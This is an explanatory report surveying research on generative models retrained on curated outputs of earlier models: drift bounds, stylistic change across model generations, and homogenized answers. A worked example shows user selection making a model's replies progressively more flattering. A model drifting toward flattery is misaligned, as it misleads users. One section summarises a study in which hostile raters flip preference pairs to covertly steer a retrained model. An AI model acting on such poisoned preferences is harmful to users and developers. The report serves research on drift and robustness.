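Image generators such as Midjourney show users four images for each prompt, and users can pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset contains only Midjourney images that users enlarged. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each new model trains on outputs that users have chosen in this way.

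In this loop, the current model produces K outputs, and a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward the user gets from it. The next model learns to match the distribution of the chosen outputs. The developer doesn't need to know the reward or collect the rejected outputs.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that each generation raises the average of exp(r) by at least

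(K − 1)/K · Var[ exp(r) ] / exp(r_max)

where the variance is taken over the current model's outputs and r_max is the highest reward available. As with repeated tilting, progress stops once good outputs have taken over and the variance has fallen to almost zero.

In the earlier plain-and-flattering example, with rewards of 0 and 1, suppose users choose between two responses. When one is plain and the other flattering, they pick the flattering one 73% of the time. The share of flattering responses rises from 50% to 62%, 72%, 82%, 89% and 93% over five generations. Each generation's gain here is 0.46 times the variance of the reward, so it falls from 11.6 percentage points in the first generation to 4.7 in the fifth.

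In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same relative proportions as in the first model. When K is very large, each generation is one round of exponential tilting with β = 1, so t generations are equivalent to a single round with β = 1/t. Users who choose their favourites can therefore have the same cumulative effect as repeated RLHF.

### What reference data protects

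Ferbach and colleagues also mix the picks with data from a fixed reference, such as the original human data. Let s be the share of the training data that comes from users' picks. Their theorem covers any s below 1/K. In that range, no output can ever become more than

(1 − s) / (1 − K·s)

times as likely as under the reference, and the KL divergence can't exceed the logarithm of this ratio. This is a ratio cap, and it holds for any number of generations because the same reference returns each time.

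If users choose from four outputs and their picks make up 10% of the training data, the cap is 1.5 and the limit on divergence is 0.41 nats. At 24%, the estimated AI share of web pages, the cap is 19 and the limit is 2.9 nats. At 25% or more, the theorem gives no guarantee.

Above that threshold, reference data still keeps the outputs it contains, such as a dialect word, from disappearing, although other outputs can become very common. A fraction 1 − s of every training set comes from the reference, so a model that fits its data exactly gives each output at least 1 − s times its reference probability.

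Suppose half of each generation's training data comes from the reference and half from outputs that users pick from sets of ten. One kind of output has a probability of one in a million under the reference, but users always choose it when it appears. Its probability grows about fivefold per generation at first, and after ten generations it accounts for half of the model's output. Every other output still has at least half its original probability, so a check for lost human content would find nothing missing.

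Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In each generation, the model produced 50,000 images, and simulated users picked 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten generations.

The second test is more informative about unintended drift. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, so it didn't favour any class by design. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward still rose before levelling off. The theorem would cover that mixture only if K was 2, so the loop may be more stable in practice than the worst-case bound suggests.

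### Hostile users and changing tastes

Some of the people choosing outputs may want to damage the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that hires people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. The average reward still rises if the outputs these people favour also tend to have a high reward for ordinary users, but it may fall if the two preferences are negatively correlated.

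In a CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users ranked the image classes in a fixed order, with aeroplanes first. Wei and Zhang's attack changed the preferences in 20% of the pairs used to train the reward model. After repeated retraining, the image model mostly produced images from the least-preferred classes. Changing random pairs had weaker and less consistent effects. The images stayed fairly clear, so checking their quality would not have revealed the attack.

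Adding real data moved the class proportions back towards those of CIFAR-10, but not towards what the users preferred. Wei and Zhang count this as a failed defence, but for someone worried about drift from human data it is partly a success, because the real data limited the attackers' influence.

Users' preferences can also change in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that biased writing assistants shift people's opinions and that AI help changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what they write. In the paper's model, users' preferences move a little towards the average output after each round of retraining.

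If the training data consists only of users' picks, the loop has many possible endpoints. At each one, the model produces a single kind of output and users have come to prefer it. An output with a large enough initial advantage in both the model and the users' tastes will take over. In a CIFAR-10 experiment where users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats took over.

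The reward is the match between an output's features and the users' tastes, so it reaches its maximum at each of these endpoints. User satisfaction therefore can't show whether the model adapted to people or people adapted to the model. Asking new users, or comparing current preferences with records from before the loop began, would be more informative.

With enough reference data, the loop converges to the same endpoint from any starting point. In the experiment, 90% real data kept the class proportions nearly even in both cases, but the proof requires a much larger share of reference data. For the very decisive choices simulated in the experiment, picked outputs must make up less than about one in ten billion training examples. Even if users favoured the best possible output over the worst by only about seven to one, the limit would be about 0.3%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these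 are worst-case limits. Only the experiments, therefore, provide evidence that the loop is stable when picked outputs make up 10% of the data.

The choice of reference data matters as well as its amount. Wei and colleagues wanted four classes of image to keep a share of at least 8% each. Reference data weighted towards those four classes achieved this when it made up a third of the training data, while an even mix of all ten classes failed when it made up half.

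### Where real training data differs

The theorems about users' picks assume that each new model fits its training distribution exactly. Real models learn imperfectly from finite data, so rare outputs can disappear by chance while popular ones gain from selection. The experiments include some of these errors, but they mostly use small image generators. Wei and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on news articles in four categories, which is very different from pretraining on the web.

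People who publish AI text on the web may accept the first draft, edit it heavily, or publish hundreds of pages to attract advertising. They don't usually choose from K outputs and publish the best one unchanged. Search engines and developers' filters then select again, by different standards. Visokay and colleagues estimate how much AI text there is, but not how strongly anyone selected it or for what, so their figures can't be used to work out how fast selection on the web is optimizing later models.

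The web also mixes text from many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks in which models learn from one another without selection. In these networks, collapse depends on whether a model learns, directly or through other models, from one that has no stable source of data. A model can train entirely on synthetic text and avoid collapse if the model that wrote the text had a stable source, so the share of synthetic text alone is a poor measure of the risk.

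The most important difference may be the reference data, which the theorems keep the same in every generation. A developer can approximate this by keeping an archive from before 2022, but the archive contains no later events, discoveries or slang. Replacing it with a fresh crawl brings in the new material along with the output of recent models. Doing so for each new model is the pretraining equivalent of a reference reset, because the data meant to limit the model's drift has itself shifted toward the output of its predecessors.

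## Measuring how far successive models have moved from human writing

Researchers can compare older and newer models directly even when the reference data has shifted. Several studies show clear changes in style between generations, and some features have moved further from human writing, but these studies don't establish that the total distance keeps growing.

### Why developers seldom report total drift

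A developer would measure total drift as the KL divergence of its newest model from the human-data prior. A base model has to stand in for that prior, and a recent one may have been trained on synthetic text itself. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, describe davinci-002, the oldest base model they tested, as the last one not trained on earlier models' output. An old base model avoids this problem, but the developer may have retired it, and the developer's newest model may come from a separate pretraining run.

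Models from different generations also divide text into tokens differently, so their next-token probabilities can't be compared directly. If one model has a single token for "goblins" and another splits the word into "gob" and "lins", only the probability of the whole word is comparable. The first model might give it 0.02, while the second gives 0.05 to "gob" and then 0.4 to "lins", which multiply to 0.02. Researchers can compare whole texts the same way, by adding up the log-probabilities each model gives to its tokens.

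Developers can't measure the total change by adding up the KL values logged in each round. In the earlier example with normal distributions, the sum was far too low because every round pushed in the same direction. If half the rounds had pushed the opposite way, the sum would have been too high, because the model would have ended where it began.

### Scoring text under an older model

The most direct method is to score a new model's responses under an old base model. These scores alone don't give the KL divergence, which also depends on the log-probabilities the new model gives its own responses. Suppose human answers to a prompt have an average log-probability of −100 nats under the old model and −95 under a perfect model of the people who wrote them. The human answers then diverge from the old model by 5 nats. A new assistant that always gives the same bland answer gives it a log-probability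 of 0. If that answer has a log-probability of −20 under the old model, the assistant diverges by 20 nats. It is further from the old model than the human answers are, even though its answer is far more probable under that model. Outsiders usually can't get a closed model's log-probabilities because the company doesn't release them in full.

The score also mixes style with subject matter. For example, an old model assigns a low probability to the name of a recent product, whether a person or a model wrote it. Scoring recent human writing on the same subjects would provide a baseline.

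*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares models on a fixed set of texts instead of on their own outputs. Researchers record the log-probability that each model gives to every text and subtract that model's average log-probability. Half the mean squared difference between two models' adjusted values approximates the KL divergence between the models.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public text collection. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte of text between a base model and its fine-tuned version, 0.95 between randomly chosen models of the same type, such as two Llama models, and 2.2 between models of any type. But storing a model's weights at lower precision (8 bits) produced a divergence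 of 0.44, slightly more than fine-tuning did. Divergence is therefore a poor measure of how different two models' writing would seem to a reader.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) extended the method to responses to prompts. In one comparison, the DPO stage of Tulu 3, an open model, lowered the average log-probability of a set of reference responses by 24 nats. Oyama et al. note that the approximation assumes both models are close to the distribution that produced the texts, which becomes less plausible as drift accumulates.

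Measurements on a fixed set of texts can miss new behaviour entirely. Suppose half of a new model's output is a kind of text that had a probability of one in a million under the old model and doesn't appear in the test set. If nothing else changes, every test text becomes half as likely, so its log-probability falls by 0.69 nats. Subtracting the model's average log-probability removes this uniform fall, so the measured divergence is zero, although the true divergence of the new model from the old is 6.2 nats.

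### Classifiers and family trees

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish human text from model text and treat its accuracy as a measure of distance. This also works for closed models, but because accuracy can't exceed 100%, a classifier that recognizes two generations almost every time can't show which is further from human writing. The classifier may also rely on a trivial clue. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) found in *Beyond "AI Language"* that models used eight different characters as apostrophes, so typography alone could give some of them away.

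Detector results are even harder to interpret when people may have used a model for only part of a text. *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?* (2025) applied a detector to scholarly papers published before and after successive GPT releases. Relative to papers from before ChatGPT, the coefficient for being flagged as AI-generated was 0.085 after GPT-3.5 (not statistically significant), 0.170 after GPT-4, 0.367 after GPT-4o and 0.603 after GPT-4o mini. This rise could mean that the models' style moved away from human writing, but it would also appear if more researchers used chatbots while the chatbots' style stayed the same.

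Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics to infer family trees of models from their outputs. They cut off passages of mathematics or code partway through and had each model continue them many times. The passages play the role of genes, and the continuations play the role of gene variants. If P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of passage g that begin with a, the similarity of two models is

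S = Σ P₁(a|g)·P₂(a|g) / √[ Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)² ]

where each sum covers all passages and continuations. The distance is −ln S. Suppose there is one passage with two possible continuations, which one model chooses 90% and 10% of the time and another chooses equally often. Their similarity is 0.5/√(0.82 × 0.5), or 0.78, and their distance is 0.25.

To deal with different vocabularies, Yax and colleagues compared only the first four characters of each continuation. They found that using 128 passages with 32 continuations each struck a good balance between precision and computation. A standard algorithm then turned the distances into a tree. For five Mistral-family models whose ancestry was known, the inferred tree branched correctly. They applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, though they warn that distances for closed models are slightly biased.

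These trees show which models resemble one another, not how far any model is from human writing. Adding a human branch would be difficult, since an ordinary passage has one human continuation instead of 32. A tree also can't represent a model with several parents, such as DeepSeek-V4, which merges more than ten specialists.

### Assistants and base models

Counting words and grammatical features shows more clearly what has changed. In the best-known study of this kind, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), summarized in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave models 500 words of human text to continue for another 500, then measured 66 linguistic features. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("killing all on board") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 1.5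 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. A classifier that chose among humans and six models was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

The Llama models are now old, but their base versions were closer to human writing than their instruction-tuned versions. Comparing old base models with new assistants can therefore give a misleading measure of drift between generations.

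Milička and colleagues' results suggest that a newer base model isn't necessarily further from human writing. The old davinci-002 matched human texts well, but the base version of Llama 3.1 matched them best overall. The match also depended on sampling settings. When used to continue text, GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well at a temperature of 1 and very badly at 0.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared writing from two generations of models with opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* of each period. Each model received an article's headline and first three words. The researchers analysed the sentences with a detailed computer grammar of English.

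| Source | Average sentence length (tokens) | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Sentence fragments | Sentences the grammar could parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% | 93.4% |
| Older models | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% | 96.4–97.7% |
| Journalists, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% | 94.8% |
| Newer models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% | 97.9–98.5% |

The journalists' writing hardly changed. On average, the older models' sentences were shorter than the journalists', and the newer models' were longer. The gap in the share of short sentences grew from 2–6 percentage points to about 30. Both generations used a narrower range of sentence structures than the journalists, and the newer models used the narrowest. The older models used a wider range of grammatical word types than the journalists, while the newer models used a narrower range.

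These differences can't be attributed to the passage of time alone, because all the older models were base models and all the newer ones were instruction-tuned. The older models were also prompted only to continue the text, while the newer ones were told to write a paragraph of several sentences, which may have discouraged fragments. Mistral 7B appears in both groups at the same size, and its share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4%, so the change can occur without an increase in model size. Gude and colleagues suspect instruction tuning, but to separate its effect from that of model generation, they would need to test old and new models at the same stage of training with the same prompts.

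Grammar also changes when models edit existing text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised human essays, and their versions had 40–60% fewer pronouns and 57–90% more adjectives than the original drafts. When people revised the essays, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

### The 2024 and 2026 cohorts

Rudnicka and Juzek controlled the prompts more closely. They took texts that six models had written for a 2024 dataset and gave the same prompts to six newer models in 2026. The prompts covered climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation, and each model wrote about 1,000 texts on each topic. Both cohorts included GPT, Claude Haiku and Mistral models.

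The researchers used principal component analysis to find the combinations of word frequencies that varied most across the health misinformation texts, based on the 150 most common words. The main combination accounted for 37.6% of the variation and largely separated the 2024 and 2026 cohorts, although the calculation didn't use the models' dates. All six 2024 models scored between 5.3 and 10.8 on it, and five of the six 2026 models scored between −11.3 and −2.1. The sixth, Mistral Nemo, scored 4.6, which fits its mid-2024 release date better than its cohort.

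When Rudnicka and Juzek reran the old Mistral 7B with new random seeds, the new texts scored close to the originals on this component. The later generation date alone therefore probably does not explain the difference between the cohorts.

The older models wrote more formally, with words such as "individuals", "informed" and "promote". The newer ones were more direct and argumentative, with words such as "because", "truth" and "not". Contractions such as "don't" and "can't" averaged 97 per million words in the 2024 cohort and 3,139 in the 2026 cohort. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for much of this increase, but without it the 2026 average was still 857.

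A model's cohort predicted its overall style better than its family did, but individual models kept distinct habits. Rudnicka and Juzek compare these habits to idiolects, the characteristic ways individual people use language. GPT-5.4 Mini used 1,236 contractions per million words, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612. Safety disclaimers became more common in newer Claude models, opening 46% of Haiku 4.5's texts, but almost disappeared from GPT-5.4 Mini's. These examples support the claim that treating "AI language" as one style hides important differences.

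Rudnicka and Juzek suggest, but don't test, that developers may have bought training data from the same providers, which could have shifted several model families together. Their study also can't show whether the newer style is closer to human writing, because the human texts came from Reddit and Reuters and weren't responses to the same prompts. More contractions, for example, might bring a model's writing closer to forum posts but further from academic essays.

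The choice of models can also affect a comparison between cohorts. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six recent models wrote reviews. On a map of writing style, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were further from the human reviews than the other two. A cohort of mostly these four would therefore seem further from human writing than a more balanced one from the same period.

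### Following the GPT line

Comparing versions of one product avoids some of these problems. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, Tanaka-Ishii (2026) compared long texts by four GPT models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, with human texts of similar length, mostly novels. She counted how often sequences of characters recur. For example, "banana" contains five two-letter sequences but only three different ones, so it has two repeats. The pattern of repetition was stable on average in human texts but shifted significantly with model size in GPT texts. This method detects differences in long-range structure that sentence-level counts miss. But the models differ in both size and generation, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

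In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked a single habit across eight GPT versions, much as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins. They took 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and had each version revise them to hold up under peer review. Another model then counted the qualifications that the original paragraph didn't support and checked whether the revision softened or retracted the original claims.

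| Version | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words of result analysis | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' originals | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | 14% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.07 | 15% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |

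Across the GPT versions, the distance from the human originals clearly grew, though not at every step. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 ran with different reasoning settings, but all the later versions used high reasoning effort, so the settings can't explain the increase after GPT-5.1. The trend isn't general across developers, since recent Claude and DeepSeek models softened only 8–15% of claims.

The difference also depended on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra only to polish text, it added no more unsupported qualifications than the authors had. A test that used only polishing prompts would have shown no drift in this respect.

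Some of the change was an improvement. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the revisions GPT-6 Astra made when prompted to address reviewers' likely concerns, comparing them with the full papers. Both students agreed that the model had changed 48 claims, and both considered 28 of those changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. The qualifications that models added were warranted less often. In a sample of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong.

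Liao and colleagues can't tell which part of training produced the habit of adding qualifications, but they found a way it could reinforce itself. AI reviewers scored revised paragraphs an average of 0.82 points out of 10 lower overall when the researchers removed only the qualifications, though part of that drop may reflect lost content. Four human readers, by contrast, found GPT-6 Astra's more heavily qualified revisions harder to read than its polished versions. If developers used such AI reviews to choose training examples, they could select for more qualifications in the next model even though readers didn't want them.

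## Why different models give similar answers

Different models tend to give similar answers to open-ended questions, and their answers are usually more alike than those of different people. Researchers measure this similarity separately from each model's distance from human writing, because two models can be equally far from human writing without resembling each other. Where developers have published a model from each stage of training, most of the similarity had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. It is less clear whether the similarity grows from one generation to the next.

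### Measuring similarity

Researchers usually compare texts through embeddings. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

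Within-model similarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses that one model gives to the same prompt. Fifty responses make 1,225 pairs. Between-model similarity is the same average over pairs with one response from each of two models, so fifty responses from each make 2,500 pairs.

A cosine similarity of 0.8 between two answers means little without a baseline. Answers to the same prompt share a language, a subject and often a format, so they can score highly even if they express different ideas. The most useful baseline is the similarity between different people's answers to the same prompt.

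### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, applied this method to more than 70 models. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations, chose 100, and had each model answer each one 50 times. For the 25 models they report in most detail, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same query was above 0.8 in 79% of model-query pairs.

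Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether this depended on the exact wording of the query. They gave 42 models four paraphrases of each of 30 queries. Responses to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, and the average for responses to different paraphrases was only slightly lower, at 0.781.

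Random pairs of responses to different queries scored only 0.1 to 0.2, far below 0.8. Jiang and colleagues describe these pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using responses from 43 of the original models. They selected pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

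In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Some convergence therefore remains under the stricter comparison, but much of the original figure is due only to the responses being on the same topic.

The two groups also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues thought that models asked for a metaphor about time favoured two ideas, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. Of the original responses available to them, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Among 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% of responses used a river. The responses were heavily concentrated on one idea rather than split into two groups. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues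 tried, so the example overstates how similar responses typically are.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' measures is hard to interpret for the same reason. They pooled the 1,250 responses that 25 models gave to a query and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight different models on average. That number would be one if each model wrote in its own way, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable, but nobody knows what it would be for 25 people.

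Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use them.

### Comparisons with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using an existing dataset of volunteers' written answers to chatbot prompts. They chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times.

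| Source of the two answers | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in Basque and Japanese, which made their answers look more varied than they were.

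The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers barely changed. The gap also remained when they counted shared four-character sequences instead of using embeddings. They don't report these checks for pairs of different models, so length and format may account for some of the 0.093.

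One-word answers avoid these problems because researchers can count exact matches. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave each of 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. When Parikh asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

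An older study recorded which example people listed first for 20 of the categories. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of people's first responses and 69% of the models' answers. Only 31% of people began their list of trees with oak. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of people, but models named it 3 times in 828 answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the people were American students in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. Still, the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

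Models that avoided the most common answer tended to choose the same alternative. Of the condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard.

### When sameness is a fault

Similar answers are not always a problem. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort prompts into eight types and define what counts as a meaningful difference for each. A question with one correct answer should get that answer every time. A math problem should also get the same answer, but the method may vary. Stories should differ in plot, setting or tone, and advice should reflect different points of view. For a prompt such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country", any correct answer will do, and a user who asks only once loses nothing if everyone else gets the same one.

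Jain and colleagues tested this scheme with 22 people and 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses. Half the people judged whether each pair differed meaningfully, without seeing the scheme. Language models that applied the scheme's definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with those people's judgments. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.78 overall and only 0.43 for questions with one correct answer. The study was small, with 15 pairs for each of the seven types tested, but it suggests that average cosine similarity over mixed prompts can be misleading.

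### Shared human text

One explanation is that all the models learned from much the same human writing. If so, base models should already favour the same answers. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this with metaphors on five topics.

In one experiment, three base models gave widely varying answers when asked to complete "Here is a metaphor about time". But when "Sure! Happy to help." came before that sentence, each model mostly repeated one metaphor. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. A model can therefore repeat itself without preference training.

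The three models had the same most common comparison for only two of the five topics, with doubt compared to a shadow and language to a bridge. This is better evidence that pretraining makes each model repetitive than that it makes different models give similar answers. The prompt may also matter, because "Sure! Happy to help." resembles how a chatbot begins an answer. If the pretraining data included chatbot conversations, the prompt could have steered the models towards that style.

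Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples. These included 30 metaphors, none of which covered the five topics or used the images the model later produced most often. For four of the topics, the fine-tuned model still produced one image much more often than any other. Adding one example of its most common image for a topic raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%. Adding one example of an unlikely comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. The model began using an unlikely comparison for time only after the researchers had repeated the example five to seven times.

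Parikh's results also support this. He gave base models the six or so most common answers in each category and measured which one the models assigned the highest probability. It was the most common answer in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

Word frequency doesn't explain these preferences. If models chose among the answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text, the leading answer's share would average 12% instead of 63%. Among the 122 words that models gave when asked for any word, "serendipity" ranks 113th by frequency in ordinary text.

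### Similar preference training

Developers also use similar methods to train models on preferences, which could push different models towards the same answers. Researchers can test this directly with Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 because their developers published the model from each stage of training.

Fortier and colleagues gave these models the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind*. Similarity was already high after supervised fine-tuning, with most queries scoring above 0.7. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. Nearly the same queries produced the most uniform answers at each stage.

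Parikh measured how conventional each stage's answers were using surprisal, which is −log₂ of the share of other models' answers that match, with a small correction for answers no other model gave. An answer that 95% of the others give scores 0.07 bits, and one that 1% give scores 6.6 bits. The table shows the average surprisal and, in brackets, how often the model gave the most common answer.

| Stage | Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Tulu 3, 8 billion |
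|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 (23%) | 5.82 (25%) | 8.69 (5%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 (54%) | 3.74 (37%) | 5.62 (22%) |
| DPO | 2.18 (58%) | 3.36 (43%) | 5.75 (19%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.15 (57%) | 3.26 (42%) | 5.92 (18%) |

In the largest model, supervised fine-tuning accounted for 92% of the fall in surprisal. In Tulu 3, the later stages made the answers slightly less conventional. Part of the fall after the base stage comes from learning to answer at all, since base models often continue the text in some other way. Fine-tuning mainly made the largest model more likely to give an answer it already favoured. It didn't increase the number of categories in which that model ranked the most common answer first.

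Preference training may still be a cause despite these results. Parikh cites a study that used a different measure and traced the loss of variety within a model to preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning can also carry the effects of earlier preference training, because its examples often come from fully trained assistants. The stage at which convergence appears may therefore not be the stage that caused it.

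### Raters' taste for typical answers

People may prefer familiar answers, and even a slight preference could have a large effect. Suppose raters' rewards include a bonus of α · ln π_0(y|x), which is higher for responses that are more likely under the original model. Exponential tilting then raises each of the original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and renormalizes, which sharpens the distribution as in the self-scoring loop.

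If a model compares time to a river in half of its answers and to each of ten other things in 5%, one round of training with α equal to β raises the river's share to 91%.

*Artificial Hivemind* provides only indirect evidence on this. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item. Scores from reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less closely when the responses were of similar quality. Some of this decline is inevitable, because there is less difference to detect. But if a reward model scores equally good answers differently, training will tend to favour the one with the higher score. The study doesn't show that the favoured answer is the typical one, or that raters prefer typical answers.

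### Learning from one another

Models could also become more alike by training on each other's outputs. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the overlap between different companies' models, along with shared data suppliers, but they couldn't test it because developers don't disclose enough about their data.

One small clue is the word "serendipity", which the base version of Olmo 3.1 never gave in 199 answers to "Pick a word". After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. DPO then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In the tool-use examples, it was the word a synthetic random-word tool returned most often. This is consistent with model-written data spreading the habit, but only retraining without those examples could confirm it.

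Parikh also looked for models that shared unusual answers. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match came from the same family, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general habits alone. Models in the same family share weights, human data and training methods as well as each other's outputs, so the result doesn't show which of these caused the similarity. None of the 5,460 pairs stood out on its own, but 96 one-word questions are too few to detect most links between two models.

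Of the four explanations, shared pretraining has the best experimental support for why each model repeats itself. The evidence is weaker on why different companies' assistants repeat the same things. The base models' disagreement over time suggests that later training contributes, but these studies can't separate the effect of similar methods from the effect of shared synthetic data.

### A common starting point or accumulation

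Models can be very similar without anything having accumulated across generations. If every developer starts with much the same web text and fine-tunes in much the same way, the first generation of models will already be alike, and later ones may be no more alike. Accumulation would mean that newer models resemble each other more than older ones did, on the same prompts and at the same stage of training. To attribute the increase to learning from earlier models, researchers would also have to show that it is larger when more of the training data comes from those models.

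The census comes closest to testing the first part. Across 58 models from six major developers, later releases tended to give more conventional answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal. But developers have also released more small models over time. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

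The trend also differed by developer. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while Claude models became more conventional at first and then partly reversed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest surprisal of all 105 models, at 1.00 bits, but Claude Opus 5 scored 1.67. The ranking hardly changed when Parikh gave three release periods equal weight, so the large number of newer models in the census doesn't seem to be enough alone to explain why they appear more conventional.

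Newer models might also agree more because they are more capable. Davey and colleagues found that models' answers were more uniform, relative to people's, in languages the models translated well. If answers also become more uniform as capability improves across generations, models could grow more similar without learning from one another.

Similarity among answers from the same model shows no sign of a large change either. Schaeffer and colleagues tested mostly newer models and found an average of 0.805, in line with Jiang and colleagues' results, although the prompts differed.

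A controlled experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would train several series of models on different samples of human text. Some series would also learn from their own predecessors, some would learn from another series, and the rest would train only on human writing. If similarity rose just as much among the series trained only on human writing, learning from predecessors couldn't be the cause.

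### Restoring variety

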